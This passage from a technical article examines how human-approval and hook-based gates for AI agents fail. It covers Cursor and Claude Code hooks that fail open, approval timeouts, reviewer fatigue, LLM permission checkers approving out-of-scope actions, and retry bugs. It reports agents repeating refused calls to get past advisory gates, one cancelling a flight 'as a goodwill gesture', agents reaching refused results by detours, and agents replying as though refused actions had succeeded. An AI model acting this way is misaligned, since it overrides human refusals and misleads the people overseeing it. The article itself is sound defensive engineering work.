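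In the second defect, the hook never started. Cursor passed the contents of an edited file to the hook in a way that exceeded an operating-system limit when the input was large. Because Cursor fails open by default, the edit could go ahead unchecked. _lonelywaitingliu reported the problem in a January 2026 version in *preToolUse hook fails with ENAMETOOLONG for large files*. Cursor's first fix worked on Windows, but a user then hit a related limit on a Mac. Staff eventually reported that Cursor no longer passed large inputs that way and that both errors should be gone from the current release.

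### Why nobody notices

An action that runs without its check usually looks like success, so nobody complains. Reddy and colleagues measured a related effect in the airline experiment. When the small model ran without any checks, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state with no error from any tool. If a check fails open in such a system, the tools won't reveal the mistake.

Seven reports on Cursor's forum suggest the same thing, though they are self-selected and weak evidence. On the bug form, users state whether the problem stops them from working in Cursor. In the six reports described in this section where a check failed to start, had its answer lost or ignored, or let actions through, users answered "no" or "sometimes". The only "yes" was for the `null` bug, which blocked actions.

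Quiet failures are also hard to diagnose. One user set up a hook to keep Cursor's agent out of a private folder and switched on `failClosed`, but the agent read the folder anyway. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, the user concluded that Cursor had never run the hook, because the hook correctly denied access when the user ran it by hand, and because marker text that another hook should have added to the agent's instructions was missing.

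Cursor's staff found that the hook had been running all along. On Windows, Cursor put an invisible character called a byte order mark in front of the hook's input. The hook couldn't read the input, and its own catch block returned "allow". A manual test passed because its input didn't include the character. `failClosed` couldn't help because Cursor had received a valid reply. An earlier report, *On Windows, Cursor's hook stdin JSON payload includes a UTF-8 BOM*, describes the same fault in the editor, and its author had also suspected at first that some agents were bypassing the hook. The fix was to remove the character before reading the input.

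Anthropic also warns about handlers that catch their own errors and return an empty reply. Such a handler "isn't failing", so the setting that blocks on failure never applies. A guard hook should let its errors reach the scaffold or turn them into explicit refusals.

### Detecting a missing check

A setting can stop a check from running without causing an error. In Claude Code, a hook meant for every tool on a server called `payments` needs the pattern `mcp__payments__.*`. The shorter `mcp__payments` matches no tool, so the hook never runs. Codex records a fingerprint of each hook that a user has trusted, and skips a changed hook until the user reviews it again. It prints a warning at startup, which helps only if somebody reads it. Cursor's cloud agents don't run the hooks stored in a developer's home folder, and they don't yet support the hook type for calls to outside tools. A refund check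 that works on a developer's laptop could therefore be missing when the same agent runs in the cloud.

The most direct way to find such gaps is to compare the checks that started with the actions that took place. The retailer should match them one by one and not just compare totals, since a check that ran twice for one refund can hide a refund that had none. Claude Code and Cursor both give their hooks an identifier for each tool call, which makes the matching possible. The log should record when a check starts and what it decides, because each of the Cursor defects would leave a different trace:

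| What the records show | Probable cause | Cursor defect with this pattern |
|---|---|---|
| An action happened, but no check started | The check is missing, disabled or unable to start | Large files |
| A check started, but recorded no decision | The check crashed, timed out or hid its own error | Invisible character on Windows |
| A check recorded a refusal, but the action happened | The scaffold lost or ignored the answer | Output lost from fast hooks |

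The list of completed refunds should come from the payment service, because a log that the scaffold writes through a second hook could fail for the same reason as the check. The invisible character on Windows, for instance, could break both hooks, and the log would then have no record of the refund or of the fact that its approval decision was missing.

A fall in the number of refusals is another warning sign. Suppose the check normally refuses 2% of large refunds. If the refunds are independent, 200 in a row without a refusal would happen by chance less than 2% of the time (0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018). A gate that handles only a few refunds a day would take weeks to reach 200, so somebody should look at it well before then.

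The products also produce their own warnings. Claude Code shows a "hook error" notice when a hook fails, and Anthropic advises developers to watch for it the first time they run a policy hook, since a hook with a mistyped path never runs. The development kit sends the application a warning labelled `hook_callback_failed`. Cursor lists the hooks it has run, with their errors, in a separate output window. If an agent works unattended, a team would have to forward these messages to an alert that reaches a person. If a developer has configured the development kit to block on failure and the running session did not register the hooks, the query stops with an error before the agent receives its first instruction.

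The user with the private folder would have seen none of these warnings, because the hook hid its own error. A better test is to have the agent itself attempt a harmless action that the gate must refuse, because the request then passes through the same scaffold as a real one. After the user removed the invisible character, the agent tried to open the folder again and the hook blocked it.

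## When nobody answers the request

If the approval check works but the manager is at lunch, the request for a $4,000 refund goes unanswered. No software has failed, so no exception handler runs. The scaffold must keep waiting, refuse the refund, send it anyway, ask somebody else, or let a program decide in the manager's place. The deadline for that choice depends on how people work, so it needs a separate setting from the time limits on the checking software and the payment.

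The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns against approval workflows with no timeout policy or escalation path, because the agent stalls indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable. When a request times out, AWS suggests notifying secondary reviewers, escalating to management, or falling back to a safe default, typically blocking the action. In Step Functions, AWS's workflow service, a developer sets the timeout on the waiting step and adds a rule that sends expired requests to an escalation step.

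### What products do with silence

Some products simply wait for an answer, as the approval callback in Anthropic's development kit does. But AWS's hosting service for agents regularly checks that each session is alive and ends any session that has not responded for 15 minutes. If the code that waits for the manager also blocks those checks, the service will shut down a healthy agent, so AWS tells developers to wait in a separate thread.

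Refusal is a common default. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, denies a dangerous command if nobody responds within 300 seconds. Nous Research's *Secure Hermes on a work machine* states that "Walking away from your desk never silently approves anything." Hermes's scheduled jobs, which have nobody to ask, also deny such commands by default, but users can set them to approve instead. Another agent, OpenClaw, by default blocks a command that needs approval if no approval screen is reachable, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. For unattended runs, Docker has a "restricted" mode that runs calls it has labelled safe and refuses the rest without asking.

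A developer can also choose to treat silence as approval. In a3s_code_core's *hitl.rs*, the confirmation code of a small open-source framework, the framework rejects an action if nobody answers the request within 30 seconds. Changing one setting from `Reject` to `AutoApprove` makes it approve the action instead. The confirmation step is also off by default, so no tool call waits for an answer until a developer enables it.

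For a short time, Claude Code continued without an answer when its user didn't respond to a question. According to *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, it picked an answer itself after 60 seconds. Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who made the change, said on Hacker News that unanswered questions had been stalling long jobs, but agreed that the timeout should have been optional. Thariq added that the question tool was never really intended as a safety gate, though some users had come to treat it as one. Anthropic has since turned the timeout off by default. Neither a question like this nor an instruction to the model to ask first is a gate, because no code blocks the refund until someone approves it.

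### The cost of allowing or refusing

Suppose the retailer's gate covers refunds and other risky actions, and receives 1,000 requests a month, of which 20 go unanswered. A harmful action costs $50,000 on average, and needlessly blocking a good one costs $200. If 1% of the unanswered requests are harmful, the expected monthly costs are:

- Allow all 20: 20 × 0.01 × $50,000 = $10,000
- Refuse all 20: 20 × 0.99 × $200 = $3,960

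The formula used earlier for a broken check gives the two policies equal costs when the harmful share is 200 / 50,200, or about 0.4%. Refusing costs less when the share is higher.

The $10,000 is an average. In most months the retailer loses nothing, but a single harmful action costs $50,000. With 20 unanswered requests, the chance of a month with no harmful action is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A team that allows actions on timeout is therefore more likely than not to get through its first three months without a loss, and may conclude that the policy is safe.

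The 1% is harder to estimate. A team would probably base it on all its requests, but unanswered requests, like those affected by a broken check, may be harmful more often than average. Suppose 12 of the year's 12,000 requests are harmful. That is 0.1%, which is below the break-even share, so allowing unanswered requests looks cheaper. But if six of those 12 are among the year's 240 unanswered requests, 2.5% of the unanswered requests are harmful. Allowing them costs $300,000 a year, and refusing them costs $46,800.

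Harmful requests and absent reviewers can have the same cause. If a fault in the order system marks thousands of intact parcels as damaged, the agent will propose many unjustified refunds while the managers are busy with the fault. The strength of this effect at real approval gates is an open question, and the six in the example are an assumption. Blocking an action that would help end an incident can also cost well over $200, so emergency steps need their own timeout rule.

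### How a busy afternoon causes timeouts

A thousand requests a month is about six per working hour. At five minutes each, the manager can review 12 an hour and has time to spare. Suppose the fault in the order system raises arrivals to 18 an hour for four hours. The manager reviews the oldest request first, and each request expires after 30 minutes.

| Time since the surge began | Arrived | Reviewed | Expired | Waiting |
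|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 18 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 1.5 hours | 27 | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 hours | 36 | 24 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 hours | 54 | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 hours | 72 | 48 | 15 | 9 |
| After the last surge request leaves the queue | 72 | 54 | 18 | 0 |

No requests expire for the first hour and a half, so the gate seems to be working. After that, six requests expire each hour because 18 arrive and the manager can review only 12. This one afternoon produces 18 of the month's 20 unanswered requests. The model uses evenly spaced arrivals, but real requests come in clusters, which would cause some timeouts on quiet days too.

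Extending the deadline to a little over two hours would let the manager reach every request in a surge of this length, because the backlog would peak at 24 requests, or two hours' work, if none expired. Escalating to a second reviewer would double the capacity to 24 an hour and prevent the backlog altogether, provided that reviewer isn't busy with the same fault. AWS also recommends letting read-only operations proceed without review, which leaves more time for risky ones.

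The manager could also keep up by spending three minutes and 20 seconds on each request instead of five. No request would expire, and a dashboard that counted timeouts would show no problem, but the manager would check each refund less carefully.

### How well people review

Evidence from coding agents suggests that people often approve dangerous actions even when the gate works as intended. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled trial with 1,053 paid testers, who were hired through a research vendor and knew they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text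 changed, so approving it did no damage.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, a separate model that reviews actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six of the 116 that the check missed, so requiring both to approve would have blocked 943. The testers' refusal rate also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

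The sample is large enough that chance can't explain the gap. It is less certain that the result applies to a manager reviewing refunds. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no code or money of their own at risk, and may have guessed that nothing they approved could hurt anybody. They saw a stream of technical prompts, whereas the manager sees about six refunds an hour and has the order history available. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better, and doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands in the trial. That rate matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that people grow tired of confirming actions, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

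Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They are not approving plans by reflex, but this doesn't show that they spot danger more often in plans, because a rejected plan may just need changes.

Too many prompts can also lead people to remove the gate. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the same problem at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users let Codex run any command that began with `python`.

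If the retailer's manager were as inattentive as the testers, the manager would approve about six in seven of the harmful requests they answered. If the manager didn't answer, a timeout that refuses the request would stop every harmful one.

### Letting an automated check decide

An automated check can take over after a request times out, or it can review requests first so that fewer reach a person. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex takes the second approach, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with it. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had also approved, so it rarely blocks actions that users would allow. It denied the action in 90.3% of synthetic cases where an agent overstepped, for example by weakening security settings, and this figure is more relevant to safety.

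Outside researchers found much higher error rates for a different mistake. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on routine operations tasks, such as deleting old files and restarting services. The permission checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the benchmark permitted. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention that limit. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved.

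Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool's output. A human reviewer with the same information would have had to guess too. The commands in Anthropic's trial were clearly dangerous, which probably explains most of the difference between the two sets of results. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again, both kinds of error fell.

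Those error rates give a rough idea of what a check might cost the retailer. If the check misses a share *m* of harmful actions and wrongly blocks a share *f* of good ones, its expected monthly cost for the 20 unanswered requests is $10,000*m* + $3,960*f*.

| Checker | Limits unstated: misses, false blocks | Monthly cost | Limits stated: misses, false blocks | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
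| Claude Code | 67%, 42% | $8,400 | 8%, 2% | $900 |
| Codex | 92%, 10% | $9,600 | 20–26%, 3% | $2,100–2,700 |
| Qwen Code | 80%, 29% | $9,100 | 20%, 2% | $2,100 |

Refusing every unanswered request costs $3,960. With these error rates, all three checkers would cost more than that without written limits and less with them. The error rates come from deliberately vague coding tasks in the benchmark, and Claude Code's miss rates are based on only 24 actions, so they don't predict how a refund checker would perform. Yang and colleagues also took the stated limits from the answer key, whereas a retailer's own rules would have gaps.

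A written limit for refunds might be "Refund only damaged or missing goods, to the original card, up to the price paid." The checker also needs the order record to apply this limit. When given the limits but no tool outputs, the nine models tested under a common procedure still missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations, because a cancellation command contained only a job number. Adding the outputs cut the miss rate to 4%.

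A checker can recognize a breach and still approve the action. Codex's reviewer rates how clearly the user authorized an action and how risky it is. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 30 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating and a medium risk rating, then approved 16 of them, usually because it judged the action small or reversible. A refund checker could likewise approve paying out $4,000 because the company might recover it. Ordinary code should therefore enforce any limit it can test, such as the price paid. AWS similarly advises against leaving the final risk classification to a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent.

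Switching to a stronger model doesn't reliably help either. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checker with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to one. But the new model refused every request for a detailed second look, and Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

The retailer also has to decide what happens when the substitute check blocks a request. Anthropic says Claude Code goes back to asking a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the person is away and the retailer's timeout rule sends unanswered requests to the check, a refund could go back and forth between the two without a decision, so one of them has to be final. When Claude Code runs unattended, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues with its other work.

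Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A cautious arrangement for the retailer would let the check approve small refunds within the written limits, and would refuse a $4,000 refund if neither the manager nor a deputy answers.

### Answers that arrive late

The manager may click "approve" after the request has expired. If the scaffold has already refused the refund, the click should not send the money, and the manager should learn that it had no effect.

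In *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, the user DevinBaillie reported that Cursor's question tool sometimes sent the agent the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have" when nobody had skipped anything. In eight trials, the false message arrived after 18 minutes to more than three hours. Once it arrived while DevinBaillie was typing the answers, which never reached the agent. Cursor's staff traced the problem to idle connections. When one dropped, the software closed the question with an empty result and reported it as a deliberate skip.

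In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, another user reported that the question panel stayed open after the agent had moved on, but that submitting an answer did nothing. The user asked Cursor to stop the countdown once somebody starts answering, and either to mark expired questions clearly or to accept late answers. Cursor's staff say that from version 3.10 the agent keeps waiting for an answer, and the question stays open if the connection drops.

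A gate should record a timeout separately from a refusal, since a manager being out calls for a different next step than a manager saying no. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's automated reviewer reports timeouts separately, with a message to the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

The gate also needs to settle close races, such as a click that arrives just as the request expires. A database can do this if the approval and the expiry both change the same record, and each takes effect only if the request is still pending:

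```sql
UPDATE requests
SET state = 'approved'
WHERE id = 5521 AND state = 'pending' AND now() < expires_at;
```

If this update changes one row, the approval counts. If it changes none, the request has expired or somebody else has answered it, and the screen should show the manager the request's current state. The manager can then open a new request with up-to-date details.

The code in a3s_code_core uses a similar method. An answer and a timeout each trigger an attempt to remove the request from a shared list, and only one attempt can succeed. But the function that accepts answers doesn't check the deadline, so a late approval still counts if the timeout routine hasn't yet run. It also reports success even if no code is still waiting for the answer, so a manager could see "approved" for a refund that will never go out.

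Late refusals need a different rule. Suppose the request passes to a deputy, who approves it, and the manager then returns and refuses. If the payment hasn't left, the refusal should stop it, because a delay does little harm and the manager may know something the deputy didn't. If the money has already gone, the system should alert someone who can try to get it back.

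## When a refusal is retried

Suppose the manager answers in time and refuses the $4,000 refund because the customer's photos show damage to only one of the four chairs in the order. The refusal should stand unless something relevant changes. But many scaffolds report a refused call the same way as a failed one, and programs often retry failed calls. The manager then sees the same request again, and if they approve it by mistake, the customer receives the full $4,000.

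Either the scaffold or the model can cause the retry. Retry code in the scaffold may repeat any call that ends in an error, without involving the model. If the scaffold instead passes the error to the model, the model may propose the refund again.

In a flowchart in the documentation of Letta, an agent framework, a human "Deny" leads to "Return Error". Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *From Denial to Detour*, read the source code of OpenAI's Agents SDK, Codex and Gemini CLI, and found that all three give the model a denial in the same form as a tool error, so the model can distinguish them only by the wording. In their tests of nine models, agents were less likely to keep pursuing a result after a clearly worded denial than after a technical fault, but they treated a failure with no stated reason much like a fault. An agent is therefore more likely to try again if a denial is reported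 only as "refund failed".

### Retry bugs in older systems

Programmers made similar mistakes long before AI agents. In *If At First You Don’t Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024) examined 70 retry bugs in popular open-source Java systems, including Hadoop, HBase and Kafka. They searched issue trackers for words such as "retry" and "resubmit", and kept reports from April 2018 to November 2023 that developers had accepted as bugs and either fixed or written a fix for. About 36% of the bugs concerned whether to retry, 33% when and how often, and 31% how to do it.

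| Question | Cause | Bugs | What it could look like at a refund gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to retry | Wrong choice of errors to retry | 17 | The scaffold resends a refund that the manager refused |
| Whether to retry | Retry missing or switched off | 8 | One dropped connection ends a valid request |
| When and how often | No delay between attempts | 10 | The manager gets the same notice many times a minute |
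| When and how often | Missing or faulty limit | 13 | The agent never stops asking |
| How to retry | Old state not cleared | 12 | A new request shows the old amount |
| How to retry | Faulty tracking of jobs | 8 | The scaffold applies an answer to the wrong request |
| How to retry | Other | 2 | |

Of the 17 bugs caused by a wrong choice of which errors to retry, eight left recoverable errors without a retry and nine retried errors that no retry could fix. One of those nine was in Hadoop, where a client program retried failed connections in a loop but correctly stopped on a permission error. But other parts of Hadoop could wrap that error in a more general exception, which the loop always retried. The developers fixed the bug by making the loop check the general exception for its original cause.

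A refund gate could have the same bug:

```python
for attempt in range(5):
    try:
        return request_refund(call)
    except ApprovalRefused:
        raise                       # a refusal is final
    except ToolError:
        time.sleep(2 ** attempt)    # a fault may pass, so try again
```

This loop is correct as long as a refusal arrives as `ApprovalRefused`. But if code inside `request_refund` catches the refusal and raises a `ToolError` with the message "refund failed", the manager can get the request five times. A unit test with a stand-in that raises `ApprovalRefused` directly would still pass, because it skips the code that replaces the exception.

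In Hive, a data warehouse system, a worker took tasks from a queue, ran them, and put back any that ended with an exception. It treated cancelled tasks as failed, so it requeued them too. The fix was to check whether a task had been cancelled before requeuing it. In Elasticsearch, a search system, a similar bug made a cancelled job keep trying to save its results indefinitely. A cancellation resembles a manager's refusal because in both cases a person has decided that the work should stop, but the software records only that it didn't finish.

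The Hive bug also shows why retries are hard to find in code. About 45% of the retries that Stoica and colleagues studied used queues or state machines instead of simple loops, and none used a dedicated programming interface for retries. Agents make the search harder because the model can repeat a call in its next step even if the scaffold contains no retry code. In the projects they studied, nearly 10% of unit tests ran code that could retry, but the errors that trigger a retry almost never occurred during testing, so the team built a testing tool called Wasabi.

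The keyword search would have missed retry bugs that developers described in other words, and Stoica and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other systems. The consequences also differ at an approval gate. Hopeless retries made jobs slower or left programs unresponsive, but Hadoop's permission check would normally return the same result each time, while a manager who is asked again might approve a request they had refused.

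### Advisory and binding gates

A binding gate blocks a forbidden action no matter how often the agent retries it. An advisory gate warns the agent or stops the first attempt, but lets the agent go ahead if it tries again.

PolicyGuide, a system for guiding customer-service agents, has an advisory gate in which a second language model compares the conversation with a flowchart of company policy and tells the agent what to do next. If the agent tries to change a record too early, the software removes the call and the second model explains which step is missing. The gate then switches off until the customer's next message.

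*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested this gate at 13 points in saved airline conversations, with scripted outputs in place of the models. The gate stopped the first forbidden change every time. When the script repeated the call in the same turn, the gate let every repeat through, whether each conversation had one repeat (13 calls in total), three (39) or ten (130). It also let the repeat through in all 13 cases where the second model crashed after the first block. A new customer message switched the gate back on, and it stopped the next forbidden change every time.

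These results follow from the design, and the script forced the repeats, so the test doesn't show how often a real agent would make them. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, provide some evidence on that. They ran an open model, Qwen3-235B, twice on each of 50 simulated airline tasks, with four ways of applying the airline's rules. The agent had the written policy in its instructions every time.

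| How the software applied the rules | Forbidden changes made | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't check calls | 26 | 39% |
| It displayed relevant facts, such as whether a ticket had insurance | 4 | 52% |
| It warned the agent, but let an identical second call through | 8 | 49% |
| It blocked forbidden calls every time | 0 | 54% |

The advisory gate issued 30 warnings across 23 of the 100 conversations. Most warnings didn't lead to an identical repeat, but the agent repeated the same call nine times, and eight of those repeats still broke a rule when they ran. In one case the simulated customer claimed that a colleague had promised a cancellation, and the agent wrote, "I will proceed with the cancellation as a goodwill gesture". The agent could read in the warning that repeating the call would work, which may have encouraged it to do so. The three arrangements that applied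 the rules had completion rates too close to rank.

Kang and colleagues made the gate advisory so that an agent can correct its mistake and carry on without being stopped repeatedly. In one recorded conversation, the gate first blocked a call, but the second model then authorized it, so the agent's retry was legitimate. They acknowledge that the second model's judgments are uncertain. They suggest persistent blocking for uses that need stricter control and advise against relying on PolicyGuide alone for high-stakes actions.

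A binding gate can do harm if its rules are wrong. In the airline experiment, a language model translated the written policy into rules for the software, and Zhang and colleagues recommend using any such rules that fail an accuracy check only for advisory warnings. Wrong judgments did harm on another benchmark, where the software had to work out from a short story whether a task was due. With a smaller model as the agent, a binding gate blocked about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct. The agent scored 0.55 with the gate and 0.63 without any help.

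These are good reasons for an advisory gate when software has to guess whether an action is allowed and a mistake does little damage. Neither condition holds for the $4,000 refund. The manager has already refused it, so the software has nothing to guess. An advisory gate would let the agent overrule the manager by asking twice. The refusal should bind the agent unless the manager reverses it.

An agent can still ask again after a binding gate refuses it. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the same smaller model used tools to work through a purchasing project, and a binding gate refused 63 calls over 29 turns. The agent tried again after a refusal in 22 of those turns. The gate was a program and could keep refusing with almost no extra work. If a manager had reviewed every attempt, each would have been another chance for the manager to make a mistake.

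### What repeated requests do to a human gate

Suppose the manager has a 5% chance of mistakenly approving a bad refund each time it appears, whatever happened before. The chance of at least one approval in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ.

If the manager has an independent 5% chance of mistakenly approving each request, the chance of at least one mistaken approval in ten requests is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The retailer loses the money on the first approval, however many correct refusals came before it. Retries at different levels also multiply. If the model proposes the refund three times and the scaffold sends each proposal five times, the manager sees 15 requests, and the chance of a mistaken approval rises to 54%.

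This calculation assumes that the requests are independent, which is doubtful for two reasons. A manager who remembers the refund and the reason for refusing it will probably refuse it again. Some bad requests are also much more convincing than others. Suppose one bad request in ten is so well written that the manager approves it half the time, and the manager never approves the other nine. The average chance of a mistake on the first request is still 5%, but ten repeats raise it only to about 10%, because repeating the other nine never gets them approved.

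Repeated requests could also wear the manager down, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". If the chance of a mistaken approval starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with each request, ten requests give a 63% chance of at least one mistaken approval.

| Number of requests | Same answer every time | One request in ten is convincing | Independent | Rising fatigue |
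|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 9% | 14% | 17% |
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 23% | 30% |
| 10 | 5% | 10% | 40% | 63% |

Assuming the decisions are independent is most realistic when each request goes to a different manager who can't see the earlier refusals, and least realistic when one manager gets ten identical requests in a minute. That manager will probably recognize the repeats, but might assume the first click on "refuse" didn't register, or might approve the refund just to stop the notices.

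The 5% is only an illustration. If the manager were as careless as the testers in Anthropic's trial of permission prompts, most wrong approvals would happen on the first request, and retries would matter much less. The testers' refusal rate fell, which fits the fatigue model, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the trial doesn't show how people respond to a request they have already refused.

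### Reporting a refusal

The simplest fix is to give refusals their own result type, so that retry code can recognize them. *Tool Approvals*, from the documentation for the AI SDK toolkit for building AI applications, lists a separate "denied" status. TanStack's *Tool Approval Flow* uses "output-error" for a tool that failed and "cancelled" for a call that the user denied. Every layer between the manager and the retry code has to preserve the type, or the refusal ends up inside a general error, as in Hadoop.

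The agent also needs to learn of the refusal at once. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, the software didn't tell the agent about a refused action until the next turn. With the smaller model, the agent's reply read as if the work was done for 70 of 86 refused actions. When the software told the agent within the same turn, this happened for none of 89. With such a delay, the retailer's agent could e-mail the customer that $4,000 is on its way.

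Agents repeat a refused call less often when the gate gives a reason. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks with a binding gate. One version of the gate reported only that the call hadn't run, while the other also included the rule the call had broken and a hint about how to comply.

| | Bare refusal | Refusal with a reason |
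|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Blocked calls per action | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Actions completed later, after the agent met the requirement | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

None of the blocked calls ran in either version. The reasons helped some agents do what the policy required, such as getting the customer's confirmation, but the small gain in overall task success could have been due to chance. Agents still repeated many calls when given a reason.

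AI SDK's suggested remedy is an instruction to the model: "When a tool execution is not approved, do not retry it". It is easy to add and probably worth including, but nothing enforces it. Lian and colleagues tested a more detailed denial label with an instruction on how to read it. The share of high-risk runs in which agents still brought about the refused result fell only from 63% to 44%. When the scaffold instead recorded the refused result and blocked every later call that would produce it, the share fell to zero. Agents still worked around genuine technical faults in 81% of runs, compared with 83% before.

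The zero follows from the design, because Lian and colleagues gave the scaffold an exact rule for recognizing the refused result in each scenario. The retailer would have to write its own rule.

### Remembering the action

The rule has to define when two proposals count as the same action. Each tool call usually gets a new identifier, so a scaffold that matches only on the identifier will treat every repeat as new. Comparing all the arguments is better, but a slightly different amount or new wording in the "reason" field would still produce a new approval request. Matching only on the tool's name would be too broad, because one refused refund would block refunds for every customer.

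| What the scaffold remembers | Same $4,000 refund, proposed again | $3,990 for the same order | Refund for another order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier of the call | Asks the manager again | Asks the manager | Asks the manager |
| Tool and exact arguments | Blocks it | Asks the manager | Asks the manager |
| Type of action and order number | Blocks it | Treats it as a revision | Asks the manager |
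| Name of the tool | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |

For refunds, the type of action and the order number are a sensible choice. "Type of action" should cover every tool that gives the customer money, so that issuing $4,000 in store credit doesn't count as a new request. The approval service should keep this list, because the scaffold, the model and any background queue all send their requests there.

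The approval service should also limit repeated requests. Each retry loop counts only its own attempts, so a limit of five in the scaffold still allows 15 requests if the model makes three proposals. With a limit of two requests per order, the chance of a mistaken approval is just under 10% if the decisions are independent. Once the agent reaches the limit, the refund should stay refused and a member of staff should take over the case. When Claude Code reaches its limit on blocked actions, mentioned earlier, it hands the decision to a person, which makes sense because an automated check blocked them. If a manager has already refused the request, the gate must not hand the decision to an automated check.

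Retry limits can also have bugs. In Hadoop's file system, a job stopped retrying only when the number of attempts equalled the configured maximum. If the maximum was negative, the count could never reach it and the job retried forever. The retailer's code should stop when the count reaches or exceeds the limit, and reject a negative limit when the program starts.

### Leaving room for a revised proposal

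If the scaffold blocked every later refund on the order, the customer with one broken chair would get nothing. The manager refused the $4,000 refund because three of the chairs were fine, but may want to refund $1,000 for the broken one, so the agent needs a way to propose that.

*Environment Steering* (2026) describes such a process for automated checks. When the software rejects a call, it returns the rule the call broke, advice on correcting it, and the data the agent should use for the new arguments. The agent then writes a new call, which the software checks from scratch before running it. If the new call also breaks a rule, the agent gets another explanation.

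Software can sometimes find the correction. After their experiment, Sankar and colleagues searched for permitted alternatives to 252 calls that the gate had refused because of a wrong argument. They found one for 88 of the calls, and 64 of these sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the corrections, so the effect on their work is unknown. A retailer could use the same approach to fix a refund to the wrong card before it reaches the manager.

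When the agent revises a refund that the manager has refused, the manager should see the old and new proposals side by side, with the reason for the refusal. Ordinary code should compare them, since the model may describe an identical proposal as new. A lower amount, a different payment method or new evidence from the customer could justify another review, but a reworded explanation shouldn't. The revision should also go to a manager even if the amount is now below the approval threshold. Otherwise the agent could split a refused $4,000 refund into smaller ones that nobody reviews.

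## When an approval is resumed, reused or out of date

Suppose the agent proposes the revised refund of $1,000 for the one broken chair late on Friday, and the manager approves it on Monday morning. By then, the program that requested approval has probably stopped. The scaffold has to rebuild the run, match the manager's answer to the right refund and send the money once. If it makes a mistake, it can pay the customer twice, pay the wrong amount or leave the approved refund unpaid.

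### How a run pauses and resumes

In LangGraph, a developer builds the agent as a graph of steps called nodes, each an ordinary function. A node pauses for approval by calling `interrupt`. LangGraph saves the graph's state under an identifier called a thread ID and, according to LangChain, waits indefinitely. To resume, the application calls the graph again with the same thread ID and the manager's answer, which `interrupt` then returns.

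The saved state contains the graph's data but not the position inside a running function. When the run resumes, LangChain warns, the node therefore starts again from its first line. A careless review node might look like this:

```python
def review_refund(state):
    amount = price_today(state["item"])     # runs on Friday and again on Monday
    email_manager(state["order"], amount)   # so does this
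    answer = interrupt({"order": state["order"], "amount": amount})
    if answer == "approved":
        payment_service.refund(state["order"], amount)
```

On Friday the function looks up the price, e-mails the manager and stops at `interrupt`. On Monday it looks up the price again and sends a second e-mail before `interrupt` returns "approved". The extra e-mail is only a nuisance, but if the chair's price rose to $1,100 over the weekend, the function pays $1,100 on an approval for $1,000.

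The usual fix is to split the node. An earlier node looks up the price and sends the e-mail, and LangGraph saves its results before the review node starts. In the LangChain forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, Anthony asked whether a node could instead detect that it was resuming and skip the code it had already run. The reply was that LangGraph has no supported way to do this. Anthony had found an internal flag, but it also turns true when LangGraph retries a failed node, so code that relied on it might skip the e-mail on a retry even though the first attempt had failed before sending it.

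Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* explains that its Agent Framework ends the run, rather than pausing it, and returns a list of calls that need approval. The application then starts a new run to deliver the reviewer's answer. It can keep the conversation in a session object. Without one, it has to send the original question, the approval request and the answer together.

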